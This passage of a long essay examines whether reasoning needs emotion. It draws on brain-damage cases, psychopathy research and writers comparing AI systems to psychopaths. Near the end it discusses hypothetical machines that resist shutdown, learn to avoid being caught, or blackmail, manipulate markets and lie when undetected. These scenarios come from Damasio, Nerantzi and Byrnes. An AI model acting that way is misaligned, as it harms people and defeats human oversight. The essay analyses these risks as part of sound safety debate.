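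In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues say that the critics have mistaken the hypothesis for a theory about unconscious knowledge. Its main claim is that signals related to emotion help people act on what they know, whether or not they are conscious of the signals or the knowledge. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a later review, instead takes the hypothesis to mean that emotion comes before explicit knowledge and contributes to it. The students' answers are much harder to reconcile with that version. Bechara and colleagues also argue that abandoning a habit requires an emotional "stop" signal, which would itself be a somatic marker. This may be true, but if any signal that changes a habit counts as a marker, it is hard to see what result could refute the hypothesis.

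How much the dispute matters depends on what else supports the theory. In a critical review, Dunn and Lawrence find that the evidence comes largely from the card game. Damasio's group say it comes mainly from the patients, who had largely normal intellect but abnormal emotional reactions. Both sides accept that the patients fail to use what they know, which is the more important finding here. The critics leave open whether this failure comes from a missing feeling or from a broken connection between knowledge and action. In their 2005 reply, Damasio's group also concede that emotion can make choices worse, and that these patients decide better than healthy people in certain tasks.

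### People who start nothing, and a woman without fear

Damage elsewhere in the brain can take away the urge to act. In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described people who, after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, would sit for hours doing nothing and apparently wanting nothing. They answered questions well and could do well on intelligence tests as long as somebody prompted them, but they stopped when the prompting stopped. Some said their minds were empty when they were left alone. Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit.

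If the borrower had this condition and her friend asked about the loan, she would tell him the amount, the due date and a sensible plan for repaying it. But she might then sit in her chair until someone told her to make the first payment.

These patients are the closest human parallel to the question-answering tools that Hawkins's supporters propose. Their condition suggests that much reasoning can survive in a brain that starts almost nothing by itself, which counts against the strongest version of the view that reasoning needs emotion. But these patients learned to speak, count and plan while they still had ordinary motives, and anyone who asks them a question also gives them a temporary goal. A brain that had never had motives might not have learned enough to answer.

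Byrnes uses the example of a patient known as S.M., who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare genetic disease. Snakes, horror films and a haunted house did not frighten her, and the day after a man threatened her with a knife in a park, she walked through the same park again. Yet she feels other emotions, has normal intelligence and has raised children. She even panicked when researchers had her breathe air with a high level of carbon dioxide. She still wants and does plenty of things, but danger counts for much less in her decisions than in other people's.

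Losing one emotion can also change what a person notices. Heberlein and Adolphs (2004), in *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge*, showed a film of moving shapes to a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides. Most people see intentions and feelings in such a film. This patient described it entirely in geometric terms, despite normal perception and social knowledge.

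A machine that lacked guilt but had other strong motives would probably resemble S.M. more than Elliot. It would be active and mostly competent but would lack one normal human concern. The comparison is limited because S.M. kept nearly all her other human motives, and they may have helped her manage without fear.

### Whether emotion and thought can be separated

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues in *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2013) that researchers are wrong to divide the brain into emotional and cognitive parts, because the same circuits do both kinds of work. The amygdala, often described in textbooks as an emotional structure, also helps to direct attention. The outer part of the prefrontal cortex, usually associated with reasoning, responds differently during a memory task depending on whether the person has just watched a pleasant or an unpleasant film. Both regions connect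 to much of the rest of the brain, and Pessoa concludes that behaviour comes from whole networks of regions.

If he is right, nobody could remove the emotion from an emulation of the borrower and leave her reasoning untouched, because whatever an engineer took out would also have supported her attention, memory or planning. This is a serious objection to the hope of making a safe machine by copying a person and deleting the feelings. Elliot's case supports the objection, since the damage that blunted his emotions also left him unable to manage his affairs.

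But shared circuits do not determine which things an agent values. The debtor who plans to leave town has the same kind of brain as the borrower, and emotion is as much a part of his thinking as it is of hers. Yet he thinks about train times, and his stomach tightens when he imagines handing over the money. We should expect such differences under Damasio's theory, because each person's markers come from their own experience. Pessoa's argument is therefore a strong objection to removing valuation from a mind, but a much weaker objection to giving a mind other values, as Byrnes expects designers to do.

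Supporters of Pessoa's view could answer that some values are part of how human thinking works, such as the early interest in faces and speech that Byrnes thinks a learner might need. Needing that interest would not obviously mean needing guilt or kindness, because a person can be interested in other people without wishing them well.

### Emotion as a value function

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed a similar case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning, Sutskever suggested "some kind of a value function thing".

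A value function estimates how well things are likely to go from the present situation onwards:

V(situation) = total reward the agent can expect from here on

Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something has gone wrong, without having to finish the game. An AI system that learns by trial and error without a value function may take thousands of steps on a mathematics problem before it receives any score. With a value function, it could detect after a thousand steps that its approach would not work, and immediately learn to avoid that approach in similar problems. Somatic markers and Byrnes's Thought Assessors similarly evaluate a plan before its outcome is known.

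Sutskever suspects that evolution hardwired the way emotions influence people's value functions, and that this helps make people effective. He thinks emotions work in so many circumstances because they are fairly simple, though he admits that they can mislead people. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide when food is plentiful. He is unsure whether an AI system could learn something equivalent from training on human text.

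Later in the same interview, he says that a value function makes learning more efficient, but that anything it can do is possible without one, only more slowly. Damasio says something similar about reasoning without markers. The delay meant hours for a man choosing socks, but it might hardly matter for a fast computer with a well-defined task.

Sutskever's comparison gives little support to the idea that a capable machine needs human emotions. A value function predicts reward, but something else has to define the reward. A chess program can estimate its chance of winning very accurately without taking its opponent's feelings into account. If emotion contributes this kind of prediction to reasoning, a machine could have the benefit without guilt or sympathy. Sutskever also describes a more extreme case than Damasio does. In Damasio's accounts, emotion is impaired but not absent, so his patients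 do not show what would happen to a person with no emotion.

### Machines with something to lose

Damasio has since proposed giving machines a kind of vulnerability, an idea he and Kingson Man published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable from Damasio's university, describes how it would work. Engineers would program a machine to treat certain internal variables as its health and keep them in balance. Good actions would steady these variables, and undesired ones would upset them. For a delivery robot, they might include battery charge and joint wear. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea.

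A developer can train an AI system to recognise distress and reply with kind words, but a callous person can learn to do that too. Damasio is trying to address this weakness in artificial sympathy. He thinks an empathic machine must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

This requires two things, and a machine could easily have one without the other. The machine needs something of its own to lose, and harm to other people has to register as a loss of that kind. A robot with only the first would look after itself, and might resist anyone who wanted to switch it off. Crable raises the related problem that threatening an AI system with shutdown could teach it to avoid being caught. Callous people can also be hurt, and many take good care of themselves.

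The robot's connection to other people matters more to its morality than its fragility does, and is also harder to build because it raises the symbol grounding problem again. Without that connection, the robot could be as fragile as a person and still give no weight to anyone else's welfare.

Vulnerability might still help a machine develop empathy. Byrnes's account of sympathy relies on a predictor that learns from a person's own bodily tension. A machine with no states of its own to protect would have nothing to train such a predictor on. Damasio may therefore have identified a requirement for one route to empathy, though a vulnerable machine could still be indifferent to others.

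### Whether the values must be human

The borrower's choice shows what reasoning can and cannot supply. Suppose that repaying the loan costs her $500 and gives her a 90% chance of keeping the friendship, while leaving town costs nothing and gives her a 10% chance. Let F be what the friendship is worth to her and m what a dollar is worth to her. Then:

value of repaying = 0.9F − 500m

value of leaving = 0.1F

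She works out the 0.9, the 0.1 and the $500 by reasoning. If F and m are both zero, each option is worth zero and she cannot choose between them by reasoning further, which is the extreme case of Elliot's flat landscape. If m is 1 and F is 1,000, repaying is worth 400 and leaving is worth 100, so she repays. If m is 1 and F is only 100, repaying is worth −410 and leaving is worth 10, so she leaves. Someone who leaves has reasoned just as well as someone who repays.

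Damasio's patients and those with auto-activation deficit give good reason to think that an agent needs some values of this sort, and that these values must affect its plans and actions. Whether they have to be human values is still an open question. Brain damage can weaken or remove a person's concerns, but it does not replace them with a complete and coherent set of inhuman ones, so no patient can show how well a mind with inhuman concerns would reason. A chess program evaluates positions in an inhuman way, and that is enough within the game. A machine that worked among people would also have to notice what mattered to them, and it might do that badly if it saw only moving shapes, like the patient who watched the film.

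## What research on psychopathy shows

Elliot lost much of his emotional response as an adult, through an injury that also damaged his judgement. Psychopathy usually involves no injury, and the callousness often appears in childhood. Experiments only partly support the popular account that psychopathy leaves the intellect unimpaired, which would mean that some people already reason well without feeling for others. People with psychopathy understand most of what researchers ask them about right and wrong, but many make poor decisions for themselves, and some of their empathy seems to depend on what they are paying attention to.

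Most of the experiments take place in prisons and secure hospitals. An assessor interviews the offender, reads his file and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the 20 items of the PCL-R, for a maximum of 40. North American researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores at least 30, while European researchers often use a lower cutoff. Perhaps 15–20% of prisoners qualify. Other studies give students or online volunteers a questionnaire, and a high scorer may be only somewhat colder than the other participants.

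### Rules that depend on authority

Children as young as three usually agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but they don't agree that the teacher's permission makes it fine to pull another child's hair. Psychologists call the rule about talking conventional and the rule about hair-pulling moral. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopathic offenders about both kinds of rule and found that they barely distinguished the two. Many writers concluded that people with psychopathy don't understand what makes it wrong to hurt someone.

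Later accounts disagree about which mistake the offenders made. According to Nerantzi, they treat all transgressions as conventional, which would mean that they think hitting someone is acceptable whenever the rules permit it. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports instead that Blair's offenders tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, also say that the adults in such studies judged most acts forbidden, while juveniles judged most of them permissible. Levy is right about Blair's adults, so the common account, which Nerantzi gives, reverses their error.

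A man who says that talking in class is wrong even with the teacher's permission may be applying rules too broadly, or he may want to look reformed to the people who will decide when to release him. Neither explanation involves overlooking the victim of a harmful act, which limits what the experiment can show. Blair's sample was also small.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test to keep them from making a good impression by calling every act seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some groups of psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

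Levy objects that the affective traits, which include shallow emotion and lack of remorse, were one of the groups that predicted errors. This is a fair point, since those traits should matter most if empathy teaches people the difference. The test also has a limit that no change of format can remove. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly by knowing how other people classify them, without sharing their view, just as a visitor to a foreign country can learn which customs the locals consider sacred without finding them sacred himself.

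### What people would do and what they think acceptable

Learning what other people think is less help with dilemmas that have no agreed answer. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are more willing to accept switching the trolley than pushing the man, although each kills one person to save five. If an emotional aversion to pushing explains the difference, people with psychopathy should be more willing than others to push.

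Cima and colleagues tested this at a Dutch forensic hospital. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 men with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups accepted impersonal harms, such as the switch, more often than personal ones, such as the push. The groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

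Their title has become a slogan, but the study supports it only weakly. Fourteen men are too few to rule out a moderate difference. On eight of the 11 dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men were on average the most willing to cause it, and on four of them the gap was 20–40%. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", which concerns choice rather than right and wrong. They again found no significant difference on a separate questionnaire that did cover moral standards, on matters such as keeping promises and stealing. But the study did not measure how much the men cared about acting on those standards.

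Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm one person to save several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is closer to direct evidence of a gap between judgement and motivation, though it comes from students answering hypothetical trolley problems. It is also hard to reconcile with the Dutch result, since Cima's men were asked what they would do and gave normal answers.

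A willingness to push is also ambiguous. A man may push because he cares about the five people, or because the rule against killing has little hold on him. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, used a statistical model designed to tell these apart. The model assumes that a person goes by the consequences with probability C. If he doesn't, he follows the moral norm with probability N, and if he follows neither, he chooses to do nothing with probability I. When acting breaks a norm but saves more people:

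probability of acting = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose a person's C is 0.3, N is 0.6 and I is 0.5. He acts 44% of the time. If N falls to 0.2, he acts 58% of the time, although he cares no more about saving lives. A second person with C at 0.475, N at 0.6 and I at 0.5 would also act 58% of the time. Researchers cannot tell these two people apart using the footbridge dilemma alone, so they add versions in which acting does more harm than good, or in which the norm requires action. According to a passage reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology, studies using this model find substantial differences in people with elevated psychopathic traits, particularly in how far they conform to norms.

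Research with the model has also produced evidence against a simple split between knowing moral standards and caring about them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which online workers in the United States judged either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's personal standards, it should have made no difference to their answers about society. *Beyond Trolleyology* concludes that both personal standards and understanding of society's standards play a part.

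Prisoners with psychopathy also judged accidental harms more leniently than other prisoners did in a study by Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012). Suppose a woman puts a white powder in her friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. Judging her leniently isn't a failure of reasoning, since she meant no harm. A likely explanation is that most people's reaction to the death makes it harder for them to excuse her, while a person who reacts less finds it easier to go by her intention alone.

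### The pooled evidence

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 participants. Across moral dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, the correlation between psychopathy and abnormal answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). Squaring that correlation shows that psychopathy accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in people's answers.

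Even that estimate may be too high, because the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain. A second analysis, with 4,294 participants, covered questionnaires about which considerations people regard as morally relevant.

| What the tests measured | Average correlation with psychopathy |
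|---|---|
| Willingness to harm one person to save more | 0.16 |
| Less mature moral reasoning | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |
| Concern about purity | −0.15 |
| Concern about respect for authority | −0.14 |
| Concern about loyalty to one's group | −0.07 (not significant) |

The largest correlation is with concern about harm, which measures what people give weight to rather than what they understand. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found a similar pattern in 222 male offenders. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but their support for authority, loyalty and purity was not lower. In the example of the employee and her colleague, this would mean a lower w with the same ability to predict how he will react.

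Marshall and colleagues think it quite possible that psychopathic people understand morality but don't care to act on it, though they don't treat the matter as settled. Few of the samples consisted of people assessed with the PCL-R. The researchers also counted willingness to push the man off the footbridge as a sign of abnormal judgement, though some moral philosophers think pushing him is right. Participants' answers had no consequences for themselves or anyone else.

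The dilemmas may also involve the wrong kind of harm. Another group of researchers found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected their judgements about physically injuring them. Someone may know that assault is wrong and still not see why a threat is so bad if nobody is physically hurt.

Young offenders seem to differ from their peers in more ways than adults do. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that juveniles with psychopathic traits are also more willing to cheat, defy authority and break their group's norms. It suggests that adults may differ in fewer ways because moral reasoning matures with age, or because they have become better at giving acceptable answers. The second possibility makes it harder to interpret any study that asks prisoners what they think is right.

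### Empathy on request

Tests of empathy rely less on what people are willing to say. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a study of 110 young adults in the United Kingdom. Those with more psychopathic traits responded less to other people's emotions but were no worse at working out what others thought. Those with more autistic traits showed the reverse. These results fit the idea that affective and cognitive empathy can vary separately, although the participants were not offenders and rated their own traits.

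In 2013, Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned the brains of adults with psychopathy and a comparison group. The participants watched clips of a hand being hurt, watched again while imagining what the person was feeling, and then went through similar experiences with their own hands. The researchers measured how much the brain's response to the clips overlapped with its response to real pain. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, reports that the psychopathic participants showed less overlap than the comparison group when they simply watched. When they were told to imagine the other person's feelings, the overlap was similar in both groups.

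An instruction cannot give people an ability they lack, so if the result is right, the participants could respond to another person's pain but usually did not. The debtor who plans to leave town may be able to feel some of his friend's worry when asked to, yet never think of it while he looks up the trains. Failing to use a capacity could matter as much in his daily life as lacking it, because his friend will not be there to prompt him. The review calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests entirely on brain activity. Similar activity doesn't show that the participants felt the same thing as other people, or that they wanted the pain to stop.

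In 2018 Lindsey Drayton and her colleagues found a similar contrast without using a scanner. They showed male prisoners a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure facing one side. When there are two dots and the figure can see only one, most people are slower to report that they themselves see two, because they can't help registering what the figure sees. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed less of this interference, though they could say what the figure saw when that was the task. So they could take another person's perspective deliberately but did so less automatically. However, in ordinary people an arrow in place of the figure can cause a similar delay, so the test may measure how readily a person's attention follows a cue rather than anything about other minds.

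The largest of these scanning experiments casts doubt on the idea that people with psychopathy can empathize normally when asked. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The researchers showed the prisoners pictures of painful injuries and explicitly asked them to imagine the injuries happening to themselves or to someone else. The high scorers' brains responded in the usual way when they imagined themselves in pain. When they imagined another person in pain, their brains did not show the pattern that accompanies empathy in other people.

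Neuroscience News's suggestion that the high scorers may have enjoyed imagining other people's pain goes beyond the evidence, because the brain regions involved in pleasure also respond to things that are merely surprising or important.

*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* found a similar split in scalp recordings of brain activity from 100 female students. The more callous students responded less to pictures of injuries when they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, but not when they imagined them happening to themselves.

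The experiments suggest that people with psychopathy are not generally unable to represent pain. Their response depends on whose pain it is and what they are attending to. It is less certain that an instruction brings their response close to normal, since Meffert's participants responded to the instruction and Decety's did not. The tasks differed, and the prisoners may also have differed in how willing they were to follow the instruction.

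### Intelligence and learning from punishment

Two meta-analyses found no evidence of the brilliance that films tend to give psychopaths. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) found no consistent relation between general mental ability and psychopathy, and Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found that people with more psychopathic traits scored very slightly lower on intelligence tests. Single studies are a poor guide. In the Dutch study, the psychopathic offenders had an average IQ of about 82 and the other offenders about 93, but Cima and colleagues had scores for only seven men in the psychopathic group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

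Normal intelligence does not guarantee good decisions, as Elliot's case showed. In 1987 the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues had prisoners play a card game in which the chance of winning fell steadily. Each card won or lost the same small amount, so if p is the chance of a win:

expected gain per card, in units of the stake = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

In one card game, a player should stop once the chance of winning on the next card falls below one half. Psychopathic prisoners tended to keep playing long past that point and lost more money than other prisoners. But when the experimenters displayed the results so far and made everyone wait five seconds before the next card, the psychopathic prisoners stopped at about the same point as the rest. They could evidently use the information when they were made to pause.

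Newman had found a related pattern a year earlier. Prisoners had to learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to and which to ignore. Psychopathic prisoners made more responses that lost them money than other prisoners did, but only when they could also win money. A general inability to fear punishment would have hurt their performance in both cases. Newman proposed that once they are pursuing a reward, they pay little attention to anything else. This resembles the empathy results, in which another person's pain had less effect when participants were not paying attention to it.

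Other researchers think the problem lies in learning itself. Blair and his colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two objects that led to different amounts of reward or punishment, and the 21 participants with psychopathy did worse than the 19 in the comparison group. In another experiment, psychopathic offenders were as good as others at learning which of two options was usually rewarded, but had more trouble switching when the better option became the worse one. An attention problem could explain some of this, since a person absorbed in collecting wins may be slow to notice when the wins stop.

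Psychopathic offenders also differ from one another. In economic games, those with little anxiety made much the same choices as patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while more anxious offenders did not.

These results count against the idea that psychopaths calculate their own interests perfectly. A purely selfish debtor who expected to need another loan would repay the first one on time. Many people with psychopathy seem to be bad at this patient kind of selfishness. But the PCL-R gives points for impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term plans, so researchers who select prisoners by their total scores are partly selecting poor planners. Finding poor planning in these prisoners therefore cannot show that callousness causes it.

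### The "successful" psychopath

To separate the effects of callousness from those of impulsivity, researchers would need to study people who are callous but not impulsive. Nerantzi calls such people successful or subclinical psychopaths and bases the comparison with AI on them. Such people plausibly exist, because the traits on the checklist do not always occur together, but there is little evidence that they excel.

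Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman estimated in 2011 that about 93% of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison, in jail, on parole or on probation. That would leave few successful psychopaths who stay out of the criminal justice system. But the estimate depends on a definition of psychopathy that includes criminal behaviour. A callous banker with good self-control and no criminal record would probably score too low on the psychopathy checklist to count as a psychopath.

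Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare looked for psychopathic traits among corporate managers in 2010. Managers with higher scores had a reputation for charisma, creativity and strategic thinking, but got worse ratings for teamwork, management and accomplishments. Some had apparently succeeded by impressing people rather than by doing their jobs well. Impressing people is a skill, but a narrower one than general instrumental rationality.

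Some evidence suggests that the emotional traits of psychopathy do not themselves impair moral reasoning. Marshall and colleagues mention an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders. Those with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, appealed to advanced moral principles more often than others, while those who were more impulsive, manipulative or antisocial did so less often. In another experiment, prisoners with very low and very high total psychopathy scores did better on a moral judgement task than those in between. If results like these hold up, callous people can reason competently about morality, and much of the poor performance comes from other traits. But a study of 29 people can't establish this, and researchers have done too few experiments on callous people outside prison to say how well they manage their own affairs.

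### Whether psychopathy is a valid category

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes much further in his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, arguing that the diagnosis should be abandoned. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes passages in which he maintains that experiments have refuted or failed to support almost every claim about psychopathy. He says that people with the diagnosis perform like everyone else on empathy tests, and that measurements of heart rate, sweating and brain activity don't support the claim that they lack emotion. He also rejects the claim that they lack impulse control. Even the serial killer Ted Bundy, often presented as the perfect psychopath, had delusions, problems with drugs or alcohol, and low self-esteem.

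In an earlier review of the behavioural research, published in 2020, Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of observable deficits in moral judgement. In 2021 the same three researchers and a colleague compared reviews of brain-scan studies with the original studies. Findings of no difference between psychopathic and other brains made up a much smaller share of the results in the reviews than in the original studies. The reviews therefore made the structural abnormalities look more consistent than they are.

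The checklist is another reason for doubt. A person can reach the 30-point cutoff for psychopathy by scoring 2 on 15 items and 0 on the other five. In principle, those five could be lack of remorse, shallow affect, callousness, manipulation and pathological lying, the traits that make the comparison with machines interesting. This would be very rare, because the traits tend to go together. But two people with the same score can still differ a great deal, and studies that report only total scores may hide those differences.

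Defenders of the diagnosis say that it predicts violent crime. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* repeats the claim that psychopaths commit twice as many violent crimes as other offenders and are at least five times as likely to reoffend violently. Part of this is unsurprising, because the checklist gives points for juvenile delinquency, varied crimes and violating the conditions of a release, and past crime predicts future crime whether or not the offender is callous. The same article notes that, after a long debate, psychiatrists did not include psychopathy as a separate personality disorder in DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders.

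The passage on Ethical Psychology objects that, on moral judgement, Larsen's review considered only traditional dilemmas, which mix concern for consequences with disregard for norms. This criticism is reasonable, since a study that combines two opposite effects can easily find no overall effect. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* defends the view that psychopathy is a disorder of moral appreciation. On that view, psychopaths may know the rules but fail to grasp their importance, so testing their knowledge of the rules would not detect the problem.

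Larsen is right that nobody has found a large and reliable deficit in psychopaths. The small correlations that Marshall and colleagues found support him on moral judgement. His claim about empathy is too strong, because the prisoners in Decety's study did respond differently to other people's pain, and so did the callous students. He could reasonably reply that such results depend on how researchers interpret brain activity and have often failed to replicate, but unreliable results are also a poor basis for saying that there is no difference.

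Much of the dispute is about whether psychopaths form a distinct kind of person. But people can differ greatly in callousness without falling into distinct kinds, just as they do in height. If psychopathy turns out to be a loose collection of traits, researchers can still study how a lack of concern for others affects reasoning, and they may get clearer answers by measuring callousness separately from impulsivity.

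### Treatment

Patients in a programme at a maximum-security hospital in Ontario took part in long, intense group sessions, which they largely ran themselves. In 1992 Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier compared former patients with similar offenders who had gone to prison. Psychopaths who had been through the programme committed more violent crimes afterwards than psychopaths who had not, while the programme seemed to help other offenders. This programme is the source of a popular story that therapists tried to teach psychopaths empathy and only made them better manipulators.

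The researchers suggested that psychopaths had learned about other people's feelings and used the knowledge to exploit them, but they did not measure this. They also compared groups after the fact instead of assigning people to treatment at random. The programme was coercive and strange, with drugs such as LSD and sessions in which patients were naked. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary empathy classes. The researchers' explanation remains possible in principle, since cognitive empathy without concern is useful to a swindler.

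More recent evidence is less bleak. At a treatment centre for violent young offenders in Wisconsin, staff worked intensively with boys who had high psychopathy scores and rewarded good behaviour quickly and often. Michael Caldwell and his colleagues found that these boys later committed fewer violent crimes than similar boys who had received the usual treatment, although the boys were again not assigned to the groups at random. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the forced-choice test, also writes in a comment on The Brains Blog that some psychopaths can be treated successfully. Neuroscience News suggests that therapists could have some patients imagine themselves in pain before moving on to other people's pain, because these patients respond more strongly to the thought of their own.

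Offenders can become less violent without coming to care about their victims. The boys in Wisconsin may have learned that violence did them more harm than good. To find out whether they also came to care more about others, researchers would have to observe what they did when they could hurt someone and expected to get away with it.

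## How well the comparison with psychopaths fits machines

People who call a machine a psychopath may be making any of three claims. The first is that a machine could be intelligent without ordinary social feeling, because some people are. The second is that such a machine would lie, exploit people and ignore the harm it did. The third is that whatever makes some people callous would also make the machine callous. The first claim is sound if it is taken to show only that such a machine is possible. The second fits some machines much better than others, and the third is probably wrong.

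Some popular uses of the word "psychopath" make none of these claims. In *All AI's Are Psychopaths*, a 2020 opinion piece in Mind Matters, the software architect Brendan Dixon argued that nobody should trust AI with moral decisions because it does not understand causes and effects. He cited a test on a simple virtual world of moving objects, in which AI systems correctly answered about 90% of questions such as what colour an object was, but only about 10% of questions about what caused what. Even for the systems of that time, this was a poor reason to call them psychopaths. The psychopath people fear understands others well and doesn't mind hurting them, whereas someone who hurts a friend because he misread her has made a mistake. More knowledge would help a machine that misunderstood people, but it would make an indifferent machine better at exploiting them.

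### Intelligence without ordinary social feeling

Byrnes argues by example that general intelligence does not require guilt, sympathy and loyalty at their usual strength. He says he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and that they understood themselves, language, mathematics and science and could carry out elaborate plans. In his view, nobody would hesitate to call a machine generally intelligent if it could do everything such a person can do.

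Byrnes needs only one good example to prove that something is possible, though two acquaintances would be poor evidence about how psychopaths usually fare. It doesn't matter to his argument that most psychopaths are no cleverer than other people, or that many manage their own lives badly.

Byrnes also concedes that psychopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. They therefore show that a mind can be intelligent without much concern for others, but not that it could become intelligent without any interest in them. The lack of concern matters more for safety, because Byrnes fears a machine that studies people closely and cares nothing for them.

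Byrnes even questions whether social instincts help with general intelligence. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the world's most brilliant scientists. This would not show much if true, because a scientist may be solitary or awkward and still care a great deal about other people.

### Amoral yet rational

Nerantzi describes both machines and psychopaths as "amoral yet rational", meaning that they lack moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion but are good at choosing means to their ends. She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with many convictions, who published his prison letters in 1981. He wrote that he knew many emotions only through words, reading and imagination. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot can detect that a caller is angry and reply soothingly without ever having been angry. Nerantzi suspects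 that people fear psychopaths and AI partly because both can fake feelings.

Nerantzi compares the self-controlled, subclinical type of psychopath with the "rational agent" of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a system that chooses whatever action it expects to achieve its goal best. Such a machine might blackmail its opponent if told to win at chess, or manipulate the market if told to make money. The resemblance is close partly because she chose types that match. The comparison tells us less about the impulsive offenders whom most psychopathy studies examine, or about AI systems that do not pursue a single goal so relentlessly.

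Psychopaths and machines also lack moral emotions for different reasons. Abbott was a conscious man who could, in principle, have felt guilt. Nerantzi thinks machines lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and argues that nothing without sentience can have moral emotions. She tries to narrow the gap by citing a 2016 study that linked psychopaths' high tolerance for pain to indifference to other people's pain. But a person who tolerates pain well is still very different from a machine that has never felt any.

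Her argument about sentience also bears more on feelings than on conduct. A machine, like the borrower's emulation, might act on something that works like guilt without feeling guilty, and its users would then have little reason to fear it.

Nerantzi is mainly interested in moral and criminal responsibility. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can reason about it. Some philosophers object that people without moral emotions cannot respond to moral reasons, so it is unfair to blame them. Most writers on AI argue similarly that machines cannot be responsible. Nerantzi asks for consistency. If a lack of moral emotions is a reason to excuse machines, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths, so anyone who convicts psychopaths needs some other reason to excuse machines. There may well be one, since punishment would mean little to something that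 cannot suffer.

### The prediction that machines will be ruthless

Byrnes makes the prediction most starkly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* uses "ruthless sociopath AI" in much the same sense, for a system that pursues its reward, or something close to it, with "callous indifference to human welfare or norm-following". Neither description includes boredom, vanity or a criminal record.

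Byrnes argues that if such a machine founded a company and ran it successfully for years, it could not have chosen its actions at random, so something must explain how it found the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the machine searches for actions that will bring about the outcomes it wants, or it has learned to do what a skilled human would do.

A machine that searches for whatever works will be ruthless by default, because nothing in the search rules out cruel methods. This is why Byrnes worries about machines that drug people to make them happy, or lie whenever nobody will catch them. He adds that anyone who built such systems in the 2010s will remember them exploiting every loophole in their instructions. A machine that instead imitates people will usually copy their restraint, because most people are not ruthless, though it can also imitate callous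 people if someone prompts it to.

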